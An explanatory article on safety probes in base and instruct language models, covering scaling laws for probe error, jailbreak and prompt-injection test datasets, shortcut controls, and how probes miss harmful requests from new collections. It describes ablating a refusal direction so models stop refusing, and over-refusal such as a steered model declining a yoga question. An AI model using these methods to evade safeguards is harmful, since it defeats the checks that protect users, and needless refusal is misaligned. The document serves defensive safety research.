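# Probes on Base Language Models Compared with Safety Fine-Tuning

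## What are base models, safety fine-tuning and probes?

A large language model goes through two phases of training. Pretraining teaches it to predict text and produces a base model. Post-training covers all later training and turns the base model into an assistant, or instruct model, that follows instructions. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with fraud or a weapon. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes a text. Training a probe doesn't change the model. A probe for harm outputs a score, which doesn't affect the model's answer unless a developer connects it to some further action.

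Probes can be used on base models as well as on finished assistants. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports on safety probes for 20 base models from five model families. If a probe can separate harmful from harmless requests in a model that has not yet been taught to refuse, then most of what the probe needs was there before safety fine-tuning, and safety fine-tuning must have added something else. We need to know roughly how probes and safety fine-tuning work to identify what was added and to judge whether a developer could rely on a probe instead of safety fine-tuning.

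### From predicting text to refusing

Before pretraining, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that comes next. The penalty, called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers outside the field, imagines a model that puts 8% on "participants" after the words "The study found that". If the next word is "participants", the penalty is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. If the model had put 50% on that word, the penalty would have been about 0.7. The procedure then adjusts the model's weights to shrink the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. No one has to label the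 text, because it already contains the token that comes next at each position.

This penalty encourages a model to track what a passage is about, since a chemistry textbook, a crime report and a bread recipe continue in different ways. That plausibly explains why a base model contains information about danger, even though the penalty doesn't depend on whether the model helps people or declines to help them.

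A base model responds to a request by continuing the text. Lambert (2025) shows this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, an instruct model built on the same base, answers in two sentences and stops. Barolo adds that base models also indiscriminately reproduce the misinformation and toxic language in their training data, because they were trained only to predict text.

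Supervised fine-tuning, usually the first stage of post-training, still trains the model to predict the next token and uses the same penalty, but the examples pair a request with a good answer. The penalty applies only to the answer's tokens, so the model learns to write answers, not requests. In a safety example, the request is harmful and the answer is a refusal. InstructGPT, an early instruct model that OpenAI released in 2022, learned from roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human writers. Recent datasets are far larger. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the recipe for Olmo 3, an open model, and uses 2.1 million examples.

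Preference optimisation works with two answers to the same request, one that the developers want and one that they do not. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a number r. Lambert sets out the usual formula for the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer to the rejected one:

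P(chosen preferred) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ, which probes also use, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Once the reward model is trained, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

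*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes one way to create safety pairs. The model answers each harmful prompt three times, and once more under an instruction that forces a refusal. If it has produced both a natural refusal and an unsafe completion, the refusal becomes the chosen answer and the unsafe completion the rejected one. The training mix also includes ordinary instructions, because the safety data alone would pair short task requests almost only with refusals, which could lead the model to refuse harmless requests too (over-refusal).

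Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations token by token, while preference methods and reinforcement learning use evaluations of whole answers and also give the model examples of what to avoid. In a newer use of reinforcement learning, a program checks whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code is right, so no human preferences are needed. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model that went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then this kind of reinforcement learning, with gains at each stage. Safety data is one of many kinds used in such training. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets in the Olmo 3 mix, contributes 10,957 of the 2.1 million demonstrations and 2,203 of the 150,000 preference pairs, while one set of everyday chat conversations contributes about 302,000 demonstrations.

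Researchers disagree about how much post-training changes a model. According to the 2023 Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which format to use with users. Lambert thinks the hypothesis gets some intuitions right but is wrong overall. He agrees that post-training draws out a great deal of latent ability in the base model, but reinforcement learning now changes how models reason as well as how they sound, and he expects the hypothesis to hold only for lighter training recipes. If it does hold for safety fine-tuning, a base model should already carry information about harm, and fine-tuning would teach the model to use that information to refuse. Probes can test whether the base model carries the information, but they cannot show on their own whether refusal uses it.

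### Activations, and where to read them

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that keep one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the text. The vector starts out as a code for the token alone. Each layer then adds to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the work of one layer in two steps:

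h′ = h_old + Attention(h_old)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. In "I went to the river bank", it lets the vector at "bank" take in information from the vector at "river". The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately, and researchers have traced much of how models retrieve stored facts to the MLPs. A model may have from a dozen to more than a hundred such layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

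Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the vector at any depth is the starting code plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It is therefore reasonable to look for a concept as a direction in the residual stream, and to ask what happens when researchers add more of that direction or remove it. Barez and colleagues call the idea that concepts correspond to directions a useful approximation with known exceptions.

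Attention in these models lets the vector at a token draw only on that token and earlier ones. In "How do I kill a Python process?", the vector at "kill" contains nothing about Python, so it matters a good deal which token a researcher probes.

For an instruct model, the choice of token position involves the chat template, which wraps each message in special markers. One marker opens the user's turn, the request follows, another marker closes the turn, and a last one opens the assistant's. The two most important positions are the last token of the request and the last token of the template. The request's last token is the first whose vector can reflect the whole request. The template's last token comes immediately before the answer, and the model computes the first word of the answer there. Researchers study both, partly because some evidence suggests that models recognize harm at one position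 and refuse at another. A base model has normally had no training on the template, so anyone who compares it with an instruct model has to choose between giving it the bare request and using the template anyway.

### The arithmetic of a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method and explained it with image classifiers. They pointed out that a network never gains information about its input from one layer to the next. Instead, the layers rearrange the information until a very simple classifier can use it. If a probe scores better at layer 20 than at layer 5, the information is therefore more accessible at layer 20.

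A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant b, and passes the total through the sigmoid:

score = w·x + b

probability of "harmful" = σ(score)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers and training had produced w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. One request gives the activation (0.9, 0.4) and another gives (0.2, 0.6).

| Activation | w·x + b | Score | Probability of "harmful" |
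|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4) | 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 | 0.9 | 71% |
| (0.2, 0.6) | 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.6 − 0.5 | −0.7 | 33% |

A high first number counts towards "harmful" and a high second number counts against it. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the sum has the same form. For a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, the probe has 4,097 parameters, while the model has billions.

To train the probe, a researcher runs labelled requests through the model, stores the activations, and adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy between the probe's outputs and the labels. The model's weights stay fixed, unlike those of a reward model, which also ends in a small linear layer that outputs one number. Training a reward model changes the network underneath, which can develop new features to suit the task, whereas a probe can only use what the model already computes. A probe also takes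 very little compute to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the model produces its activations anyway, so the probe's arithmetic is the only extra computation. Their simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores, while many studies use a single token position.

A second way to get a direction requires no fitting. The researcher averages the activations of the harmful requests, averages those of the harmless ones, and subtracts:

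r = mean(x over harmful requests) − mean(x over harmless requests)

If the two toy activations were the averages of their groups, this difference-of-means direction would be (0.7, −0.2). Multiplying each activation by it gives 0.55 for the first and 0.02 for the second, so the order is the same as before even though the direction differs from w. The two methods can differ more on real data. A trained probe uses any pattern that separates the labels, including accidental ones. The difference of means depends only on the two averages, not on how widely the examples scatter around them.

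### AUROC, thresholds and false alarms

Most studies grade probes by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly picked harmful example above a randomly picked harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.71, 0.60 and 0.40, and three harmless ones score 0.45, 0.33 and 0.20. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible harmful-harmless pairs, all except 0.40 against 0.45, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so neither b nor the sigmoid affects it, and it can be computed for a difference-of-means direction as well as for a trained probe.

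To use a probe as a safeguard, the developer sets a threshold, and any request that scores above it triggers an action, such as a block or a closer check. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe in the example catches two of the three harmful requests and raises no false alarms. At 0.35, it catches all three but also flags a harmless one. The AUROC is 0.89 in both cases because it measures only how well the probe ranks the requests.

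AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare harmful requests are, although the number of false alarms per correct catch depends on it heavily. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a probe's threshold catches 90% of the harmful ones while flagging 1% of the rest, the probe makes 90 correct catches and 999 false alarms. A probe with a high AUROC on a balanced test set can still raise more false alarms than most users would tolerate. Kramár and colleagues, who built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, therefore chose thresholds using a weighted sum of errors that gave the most weight to false alarms on unrelated, harmless traffic. They add that cybersecurity is a difficult case because attackers' requests closely resemble common and valuable requests from defenders.

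### Testing whether a direction matters

A probe can show that a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, but this difference may not affect what the model writes. Two interventions can test for an effect. Steering adds a direction to the activations to test how it affects behaviour, and ablation removes a direction to test whether a behaviour depends on it.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, it found one difference-of-means direction that affected refusal. Removing this direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model refused to list three benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

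Arditi and colleagues computed candidate refusal directions by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average activation on harmful ones. The same subtraction yields a detector of harm, and a direction may separate harmful from harmless requests very well but have little effect on refusal. The interventions justify calling theirs a refusal direction. They computed a candidate at every layer and at every template token after the request, then kept the one that controlled refusal best while disturbing the model's other behavior least. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only or complete way a model represents it. All 13 models Arditi and colleagues studied had been through safety fine-tuning, so their main result doesn't show where the direction came from, though their shorter check of base models bears on that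 question.

### Decoding, use and refusal

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a classifier can decode harm from the model's activations, whether the model uses that information, and whether the model refuses. Answering yes to one does not settle the others.

Decoding is the easiest to establish, but a high score can mislead because a flexible enough classifier can succeed by memorising its training examples. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend a control in which the researcher shuffles the labels at random and trains the probe again. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its success on the real ones is little evidence about the model. A low score is also ambiguous. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether it can be decoded linearly, and cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered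 sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones. If a linear probe fails to find harm in a small base model, the result shows only that no linear probe of that kind could decode it there.

It is harder to show that a model uses the information a probe finds. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that activations contain more information than the model's next-token predictions reveal. Some of it may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) measures this gap by comparing two scores for the same layer. The first is how much a trained probe can recover about the next token, and the second is how much the model's own output step recovers without any added training. Where the probe recovers more, the layer contains information that has not yet fully reached the output. Steering and ablation give more direct evidence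 of use, but an ablation that has no effect is only weak evidence that the information is unused, because the model may hold the same information in several places and lose only one copy.

Only a model's answers can show whether it refuses. A base model might have plenty of information about harm without tending to act on it. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that a preference for harmless over harmful tasks is small or near zero in base models and emerges through post-training. In instruct models, recognising a harmful request and predicting a harmful answer are also separate tasks. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, trained a probe for each and ran both on a request to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. The probe for harmful requests gave 0.998, and the probe for unsafe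 answers gave 0.069. Both were right, because the request was harmful and the model declined it.

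## How well can a probe detect harmful requests in a base model?

On an easy test, a probe can separate harmful from harmless requests in a base model almost perfectly. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained small classifiers on the activations of base and chat models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers trained on activations from beyond the first few layers were more than 95% accurate, and they did about as well on base models as on chat models. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining rather than in alignment. But their harmful requests came from three public collections, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. The two groups probably also differed in topic and style, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting those differences instead of harm.

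Many public safety datasets have a similar weakness. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei tried 26 of them on the base model Qwen2.5-7B. On the 14 where they could run a simple word-count classifier for comparison, word counts alone gave an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. On half of these, a probe trained on only 32 labelled examples already reached 0.90, which leaves little room to measure whether a larger model or more labels would help. Other public datasets are harder but run out of examples while the probe is still improving. None of the 14 provided more than about 32,000 training labels.

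### Six datasets of near-identical pairs

Wu and Wei built six datasets from minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that match except for the words that decide the label. Each dataset has up to a million training labels. In one pair from the general-harm dataset, the harmful request asks which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and the harmless one asks the same about "stage money". Claude made the pairs by rewriting requests from 31 public sources as a real person might type them, then writing a harmless version of each that kept as many of the words as possible. The median pair differs in seven words.

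The jailbreak and prompt-injection datasets reuse these requests. A jailbreak is text, such as instructions to play a character without rules, that pushes a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Both requests in a pair go inside the same jailbreak or are encoded the same way, for example by replacing letters with digits. In prompt injection, both go inside the same email, web page or other data that an AI agent might read during a task.

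In the policy-violation dataset, each text appears once with a rule it breaks and once with a rule it doesn't, so a probe that only detects harm in general can't distinguish the two versions. The last two datasets concern truth. A truth pair gives a correct and an incorrect version of a statement, for example that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army or in the Marine Corps. In a sycophancy pair, an assistant agrees with a user's claim, which is true in one version and false in the other.

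The labels are somewhat noisy. A check of each general-harm request on its own flagged 5.26% of the pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear, and Wu and Wei kept those pairs. A high score on this dataset shows that a probe can tell which request in a pair Claude wrote as the harmful one, which usually, but not always, matches whether the request is harmful.

The main results cover 20 base models. Seven are Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (0.5B to 72B), and the other 13 come from the Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 families. For each model and dataset, Wu and Wei trained probes with ten different numbers of labels, from 32 to a million, and tested them on 36,000 separate examples. They put every text into a chat template.

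The experiments compared two kinds of probe. The last-token probe is a logistic regression that reads a single layer at the template's last token. The all-layer probe reads every layer at every token, smooths the scores along the text and takes the highest. On Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352.

### How the error falls with model size and labels

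Wu and Wei report the error E = 1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 at chance and 0 for a perfect probe. They first worked out their formulas on truth judgement, with the all-layer probe and the Qwen2.5 models. With a million labels, the error fell from 0.18 on the 0.5B model to 0.056 on the 72B model, and it followed a power law:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the error the formula gives for a model with one billion parameters, and α sets how quickly the error falls as models grow. The fit gives A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Doubling the model's size therefore multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. All seven models lie within 0.012 of this curve.

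E(N) is a floor, the error that a probe on a model of that size approaches when it has plenty of labels. With fewer labels, the error lies somewhere between the floor and chance:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

D is the number of labels and B is a constant, here 3,400. The final fraction is the share of the gap between chance and the floor that the probe has yet to close. It is 1 with no labels, falls to one half when D = B/√N, and approaches 0 as D grows. Because of the square root, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to close the same share of the gap. The square root is empirical. When Wu and Wei fitted the halfway point separately for each model, it fell from about 8,200 labels at 0.5B to about 240 at 72B, roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

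For a model with 7 billion parameters, the floor is:

E(7) = 0.15 × 7^(−0.22) ≈ 0.098

With 1,000 labels, D√N is about 2,646, so 3,400 / (3,400 + 2,646), or 56%, of the distance remains:

E(7, 1,000) ≈ 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.56 ≈ 0.32

With 100,000 labels, only 1.3% remains:

E(7, 100,000) ≈ 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.013 ≈ 0.10

Increasing the number of labels a hundredfold raises the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.90. More labels beyond that would help very little, because the error is already close to the minimum for this model. Only a larger or better model would lower it much further.

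Qwen2.5-7B did somewhat worse than the formula predicts. Its error stayed above 0.10 even with a million labels. Its halfway point was 2,132 labels, whereas the formula gives about 1,300, and using 2,132 would raise the estimated error at 1,000 labels from 0.32 to 0.37. The formula describes the trend across model sizes better than it describes any one model. Across all 70 combinations of model and label count, its predictions were off by 0.030 (root mean square) and by 0.115 at worst.

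The same kind of curve fits the other four families, but with different slopes. Doubling the size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 in Ministral-3. Some of these slopes are uncertain because they come from few model sizes, only three for Ministral-3 and two for OLMo-3. When Wu and Wei fitted just two neighbouring Qwen2.5 models at a time, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and it did not settle until the largest model in the fit was about ten times the size of the smallest.

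Longer pretraining also lowers the error. The developers of OLMo-3 released intermediate pretraining checkpoints, and Wu and Wei ran the last-token probe on them with a million truth labels. The error for the 7B model was 0.286 after 10,000 training steps, 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and 0.111 in the finished base model. Most of the information about truth that the probe reads therefore forms well before a model learns to refuse anything. Wu and Wei didn't repeat this test with the harm datasets.

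### Results for harm, jailbreaks and policy violations

Judging truth is a demanding test because a model may not know the fact in question. Recognising a harmful request depends less on obscure facts and is easier for probes. The table gives the constants that Wu and Wei fitted for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5 and the number of labels the probe actually needed to reach an AUROC of 0.90. A dash means that a million labels were not enough.

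| Dataset | A | α | B | Labels at 0.5B | Labels at 7B | Labels at 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.412 | 112 | 560,000 | 920 | 120 |
| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.411 | 1,326 | – | 3,000 | 780 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.189 | 111 | – | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Truth | 0.147 | 0.216 | 3,427 | – | – | 2,900 |
| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.162 | 2,388 | – | 220,000 | 88,000 |
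| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | 2,135 | – | – | 20,000 |

On general harm, the fitted floor for a 7B model is about 0.024, an AUROC of nearly 0.98. So the activations of a moderately sized base model contain enough information to separate most harmful requests from harmless ones, even when the two share most of their words. The 0.5B model, however, needed about 600 times as many labels as the 7B model to reach an AUROC of 0.90.

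The same kind of request is much harder to detect inside a jailbreak. The floor for a 7B model rises to about 0.115, nearly five times the floor for plain requests, and the probe on Qwen2.5-7B needed 61,000 labels to reach even 0.85. This may be partly because one in five examples encodes the request, so the words that show whether it is harmful don't appear in plain text. But a developer who wants to use a probe as a safeguard will care about jailbreaks in particular, and the figure for plain requests would make that developer overconfident.

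Doubling the model's size helps least on policy violations, where it cuts the error by 11%. This dataset also has the noisiest labels, since they combine human votes, category lists and judgements by language models, so it's hard to tell how much of the remaining error comes from the labels rather than the models.

The formula for labels fits general harm poorly. For a 7B model, it implies that roughly 700 labels are enough for an AUROC of 0.95, but Qwen2.5-7B needed 19,000. The probe improves quickly at first and then much more slowly than the formula allows. Wu and Wei also give a version with an extra exponent g, which makes the curve more gradual when it is below 1:

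E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g)

With g = 0.42 and B refitted to 53, the estimate becomes roughly 17,000 labels, which is close to the actual number. The typical error on general harm drops from 0.040 to 0.012. Prompt injection and the last-token probe on truth also need the exponent. The longer formula is therefore better for planning a probe for harmful requests, because the simple one can underestimate the labels needed by a factor of more than 20.

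### Predicting the next larger model

The formulas would be most useful if a developer could fit them on small models to predict how well a probe will do on a larger one. To test this, Wu and Wei fitted the size formula on at least the three smallest models of a family and predicted the error on the next size up, with all the labels they had. The prediction was within 0.02 of the real error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. Extending a straight line through the two largest models in the fit gave a prediction within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

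These numbers look better than they are, because neighbouring models don't differ much and an error of 0.02 is large when the total is only 0.05. A stricter test counts a prediction as correct if it is within 25% of the real error. The formula again passed in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for the assumption that the next model would do as well as the last one. The formula is clearly better than that assumption, though by less than the first comparison might suggest.

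Predictions for smaller numbers of labels were worse. Over whole learning curves, from 32 labels up, only 47% were within 0.02. When Wu and Wei used just the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models to predict results for the 32B and 72B models, 68% of predictions were within 0.02 with the most labels, but 39% were over whole curves. The formulas predict how good a probe is likely to get more reliably than how many labels it will need.

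The formulas can also help people choose between collecting more labels and moving to a larger model. If computation is measured as the number of parameters times the number of labels, the formulas picked the option that needed less computation in 33 of 45 cases where one clearly needed less. This measure leaves out the cost of producing the labels, which could easily change which option is better.

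Wu and Wei also fitted the formulas to the share of positive examples that a probe misses when its threshold allows 1% false alarms. For the all-layer probe on four of the datasets, the formulas were typically off by between 0.022 and 0.058. The approach therefore also works for a measure closer to real use than AUROC.

### Which tokens and layers to read

Which probe works better depends on the number of labels. On truth judgement with Qwen2.5, the last-token probe, which reads one layer at one token, did better when labels were scarce, by as much as 0.28 AUROC with 32 labels on the 72B model. The all-layer probe overtook it at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. The all-layer probe probably needs more labels because it has many more weights to learn, 655,360 compared with 8,192 at 72B. With a million labels, it led by 0.08 on the 0.5B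 model but by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models.

The choice of layer matters more. With 100,000 truth labels, Wu and Wei found that a last-token probe on the first layer performed close to chance, and that the best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the network. Using the last layer instead of the best one raised the error by 0.018 to 0.085. This may be because the final layers adapt the model's activations for predicting the next token, which makes other information harder to read.

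Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network barely changed the results at a million labels, which suggests that a linear probe misses little of the truth information available at that layer and token. Other tokens contain additional information. Letting the probe learn how much weight to give each of the last 64 tokens reduced its error by 0.025 to 0.046 with 10,000 labels, but using the last token alone worked better with 100 labels.

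In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, using a set of 450 prompts, XSTest. The selected layers were typically in a similar part of the network, between a little over half and about 85% of the way through. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on kinds of XSTest prompts left out of training, but only 0.67 to 0.84 on prompts from another dataset, OR-Bench.

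### One layer and 500 examples

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, asked how far a developer could get with one layer and a few hundred labels. They used 250 safe and 250 unsafe texts to find a direction at every layer with linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction that best separates the two averages relative to the spread within each group:

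w ∝ S_W⁻¹ (mean of unsafe − mean of safe)

S_W measures how widely examples scatter around their group's average. If they scattered equally in every direction, w would be the difference-of-means direction. Ermellino and colleagues then used 100 other examples to pick the layer where this direction gave the highest AUROC, and trained a linear classifier on that layer. In every case they checked, the chosen layer was within 0.015 AUROC of the best layer.

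Of the eight models the paper describes as pretrained, three have the names of base models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2-1.5B. TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat is an instruct model, and the other four, including BERT, are encoders, which turn text into vectors and don't write answers. Only the results for the first three bear directly on base models, and all three are small.

Ermellino and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe texts that the probe flags):

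F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On PolyGuard, a benchmark with safety rules for eight domains, a logistic-regression probe on Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.99 for finance, 0.98 for law, 0.96 for cybersecurity and 0.80 to 0.83 for social media. It scored 0.88 on prompt injection and 0.75 on ToxiGen, a dataset of subtle hate speech. With only 200 training examples per language, its scores in 16 languages other than English ranged from 0.75 in Arabic to 0.84 in German.

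The lower scores are weaker than they may look. If half the texts in a test are unsafe, a classifier that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A score of 0.75 would be a modest improvement on that. The highest scores also need caution. On education and human resources, BERT's input embeddings gave an AUROC of 0.97 or more before any layer had combined information from different words, so vocabulary probably explains much of the separation in those domains.

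More labels didn't help much with the subtle cases. On ToxiGen, the score for Llama-3.2-3B rose from 0.736 with 100 examples per class to 0.767 with 1,000, and stayed there with 5,000. This fits a limit that depends on the model. The best layers for Llama-3.2-3B were near the middle of the network, earlier than the best layers Wu and Wei found for truth, but many later layers did almost as well.

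Ermellino and colleagues compared their probes with guard models, separate language models fine-tuned to classify unsafe text. The probe on Llama-3.2-3B beat all of them on every English test. In finance, for example, the strongest guard model, Granite Guardian, scored 0.88 against the probe's 0.99. Processing ToxiGen took about 16 minutes with the probe, including the search for a layer, and between 34 minutes and 7 hours with the guard models. However, each probe was trained on labelled examples from the same dataset it was tested on, while the guard models were used as released and had been trained on other definitions of unsafe text. The comparison shows that a few hundred examples labelled under a developer's own rules are very useful, but not that a probe would beat a guard model trained on those same examples.

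Ermellino and colleagues also claim that the direction they found plays a causal part in how a model handles safety. To test this, they subtracted some of the probe's direction from the activations of unsafe texts it had caught, then ran the same probe on the result. The probe now classified nearly all of the texts as safe, while subtracting a random direction had almost no effect. But the probe's score is w·x + b, where w is its direction and x is the activations, so subtracting enough of w from x will always push the score below the threshold, whatever the model does with that direction. To test whether the model uses the direction, they would have had to pass the changed activations through the remaining layers and see whether the model's answers changed.

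## Does the probe detect harm or only alarming words?

A probe with a high AUROC may have learned little more than a list of alarming words, such as "bomb", "hack" and "steal". The harmful and harmless requests often come from different sources, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, and the probe can score well by detecting any difference between them. A probe that relies on alarming words could miss a harmful request in innocent language and flag a nurse's question about overdoses.

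A high probe score does not always show that pretraining teaches a model to recognise harm. Every language model receives the words of the request as input, and if those words alone are enough to predict the label, a high score is evidence about the dataset rather than the model.

### Controls for shortcuts

The most direct control is a text-only classifier, which sees the request but none of the model's activations. The usual version counts the words, gives rare words more weight than common ones (a scheme called TF-IDF), and fits a logistic regression:

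score = Σ c_t · v_t + b

Here c_t is the weighted count of word t, and v_t is how strongly that word points towards "harmful". *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about a model's internals only if the probe beats both this kind of classifier and a rule that always guesses the more common label. The relevant measure is the probe's lead over the strongest baseline, not its raw accuracy.

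On some safety tasks, a probe can't beat a text-only classifier by much because the classifier already scores high. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), text-only classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak detection. They did worse on sentiment, where counting words doesn't show that "not bad" is praise. Their toxicity score fell from 0.90 with about 5,000 labels to 0.84 with 500, so a fair comparison gives the text-only classifier and the probe the same number of labels.

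Barez and colleagues recommend shuffling the labels as a control for memorisation. This control can't show whether a probe relies on keywords, because shuffling also breaks the link between the keywords and the labels.

An untrained network with the same architecture as the real model is more useful here. Its weights are random, so it has no information about what words mean. If a probe on its activations scores well above chance, the dataset contains shortcuts.

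The remaining controls change the test data. Matched pairs, like those of Wu and Wei, keep most of the wording the same. Out-of-distribution tests use requests from a collection not used in training, where shortcuts the probe learned may no longer work. But a drop in performance on new data can have other causes. The new collection may use a different definition of harm, or the probe's scores may all be higher or lower on it, so the old threshold is in the wrong place.

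### Probes on new and altered requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied several of these controls to seven instruct models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support vector machine, a linear-style classifier, on the last layer's activations at the last token. Its accuracy was above 98% when the test requests came from the same collections as the training requests.

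They then trained probes on harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and harmful ones from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the probes' accuracy, in percent, for two of the models. Dolly contains only harmless requests, and HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful ones.

| Model | Harmful training data | Same collections | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
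|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BeaverTails | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | BeaverTails | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

Every HarmBench request is harmful, so 7.5% accuracy on HarmBench means the probe flagged 7.5% of the requests and classified the rest as harmless. It would be nearly useless as a safeguard. But accuracy on a dataset with only one label doesn't measure ranking. The probe might still have scored most HarmBench requests above most Dolly requests, with nearly all of both below the threshold. AUROC would have shown whether it did.

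The same thing happened with base models, so safety fine-tuning neither caused the problem nor fixed it. After training on BeaverTails, probes caught 33.1% of AdvBench requests on the base version of Gemma-3-4B and 34.2% on the instruct version, compared with 46.7% and 41.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and 45.7% and 43.4% for Qwen2.5-14B. The base models did better in two of the three families, although Wang and colleagues describe the instruct models as marginally better.

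Wang and colleagues tested whether words alone could separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained naive Bayes classifiers, which compare how often each word or short phrase occurs in the harmful and harmless examples. On requests from the same collections, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. The probes could therefore have reached high accuracy on these requests without detecting harm. They may still detect it, because two classifiers can both score close to 100% while working in different ways.

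Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making "a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify these cleaned requests as harmless. With Alpaca as the harmless training data, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified only 20.6% of the cleaned AdvBench requests as harmless. Across three models, four harmful datasets and two harmless ones, the share of cleaned requests classified correctly ranged from 8% to 37%.

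These probes didn't depend only on alarming words, since they still flagged most requests after those words were removed. They also responded to how requests in the collections were phrased. When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned requests, the Llama probe classified 96.0% of them as harmless. Alarming words still had an effect. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which deliberately contain such words.

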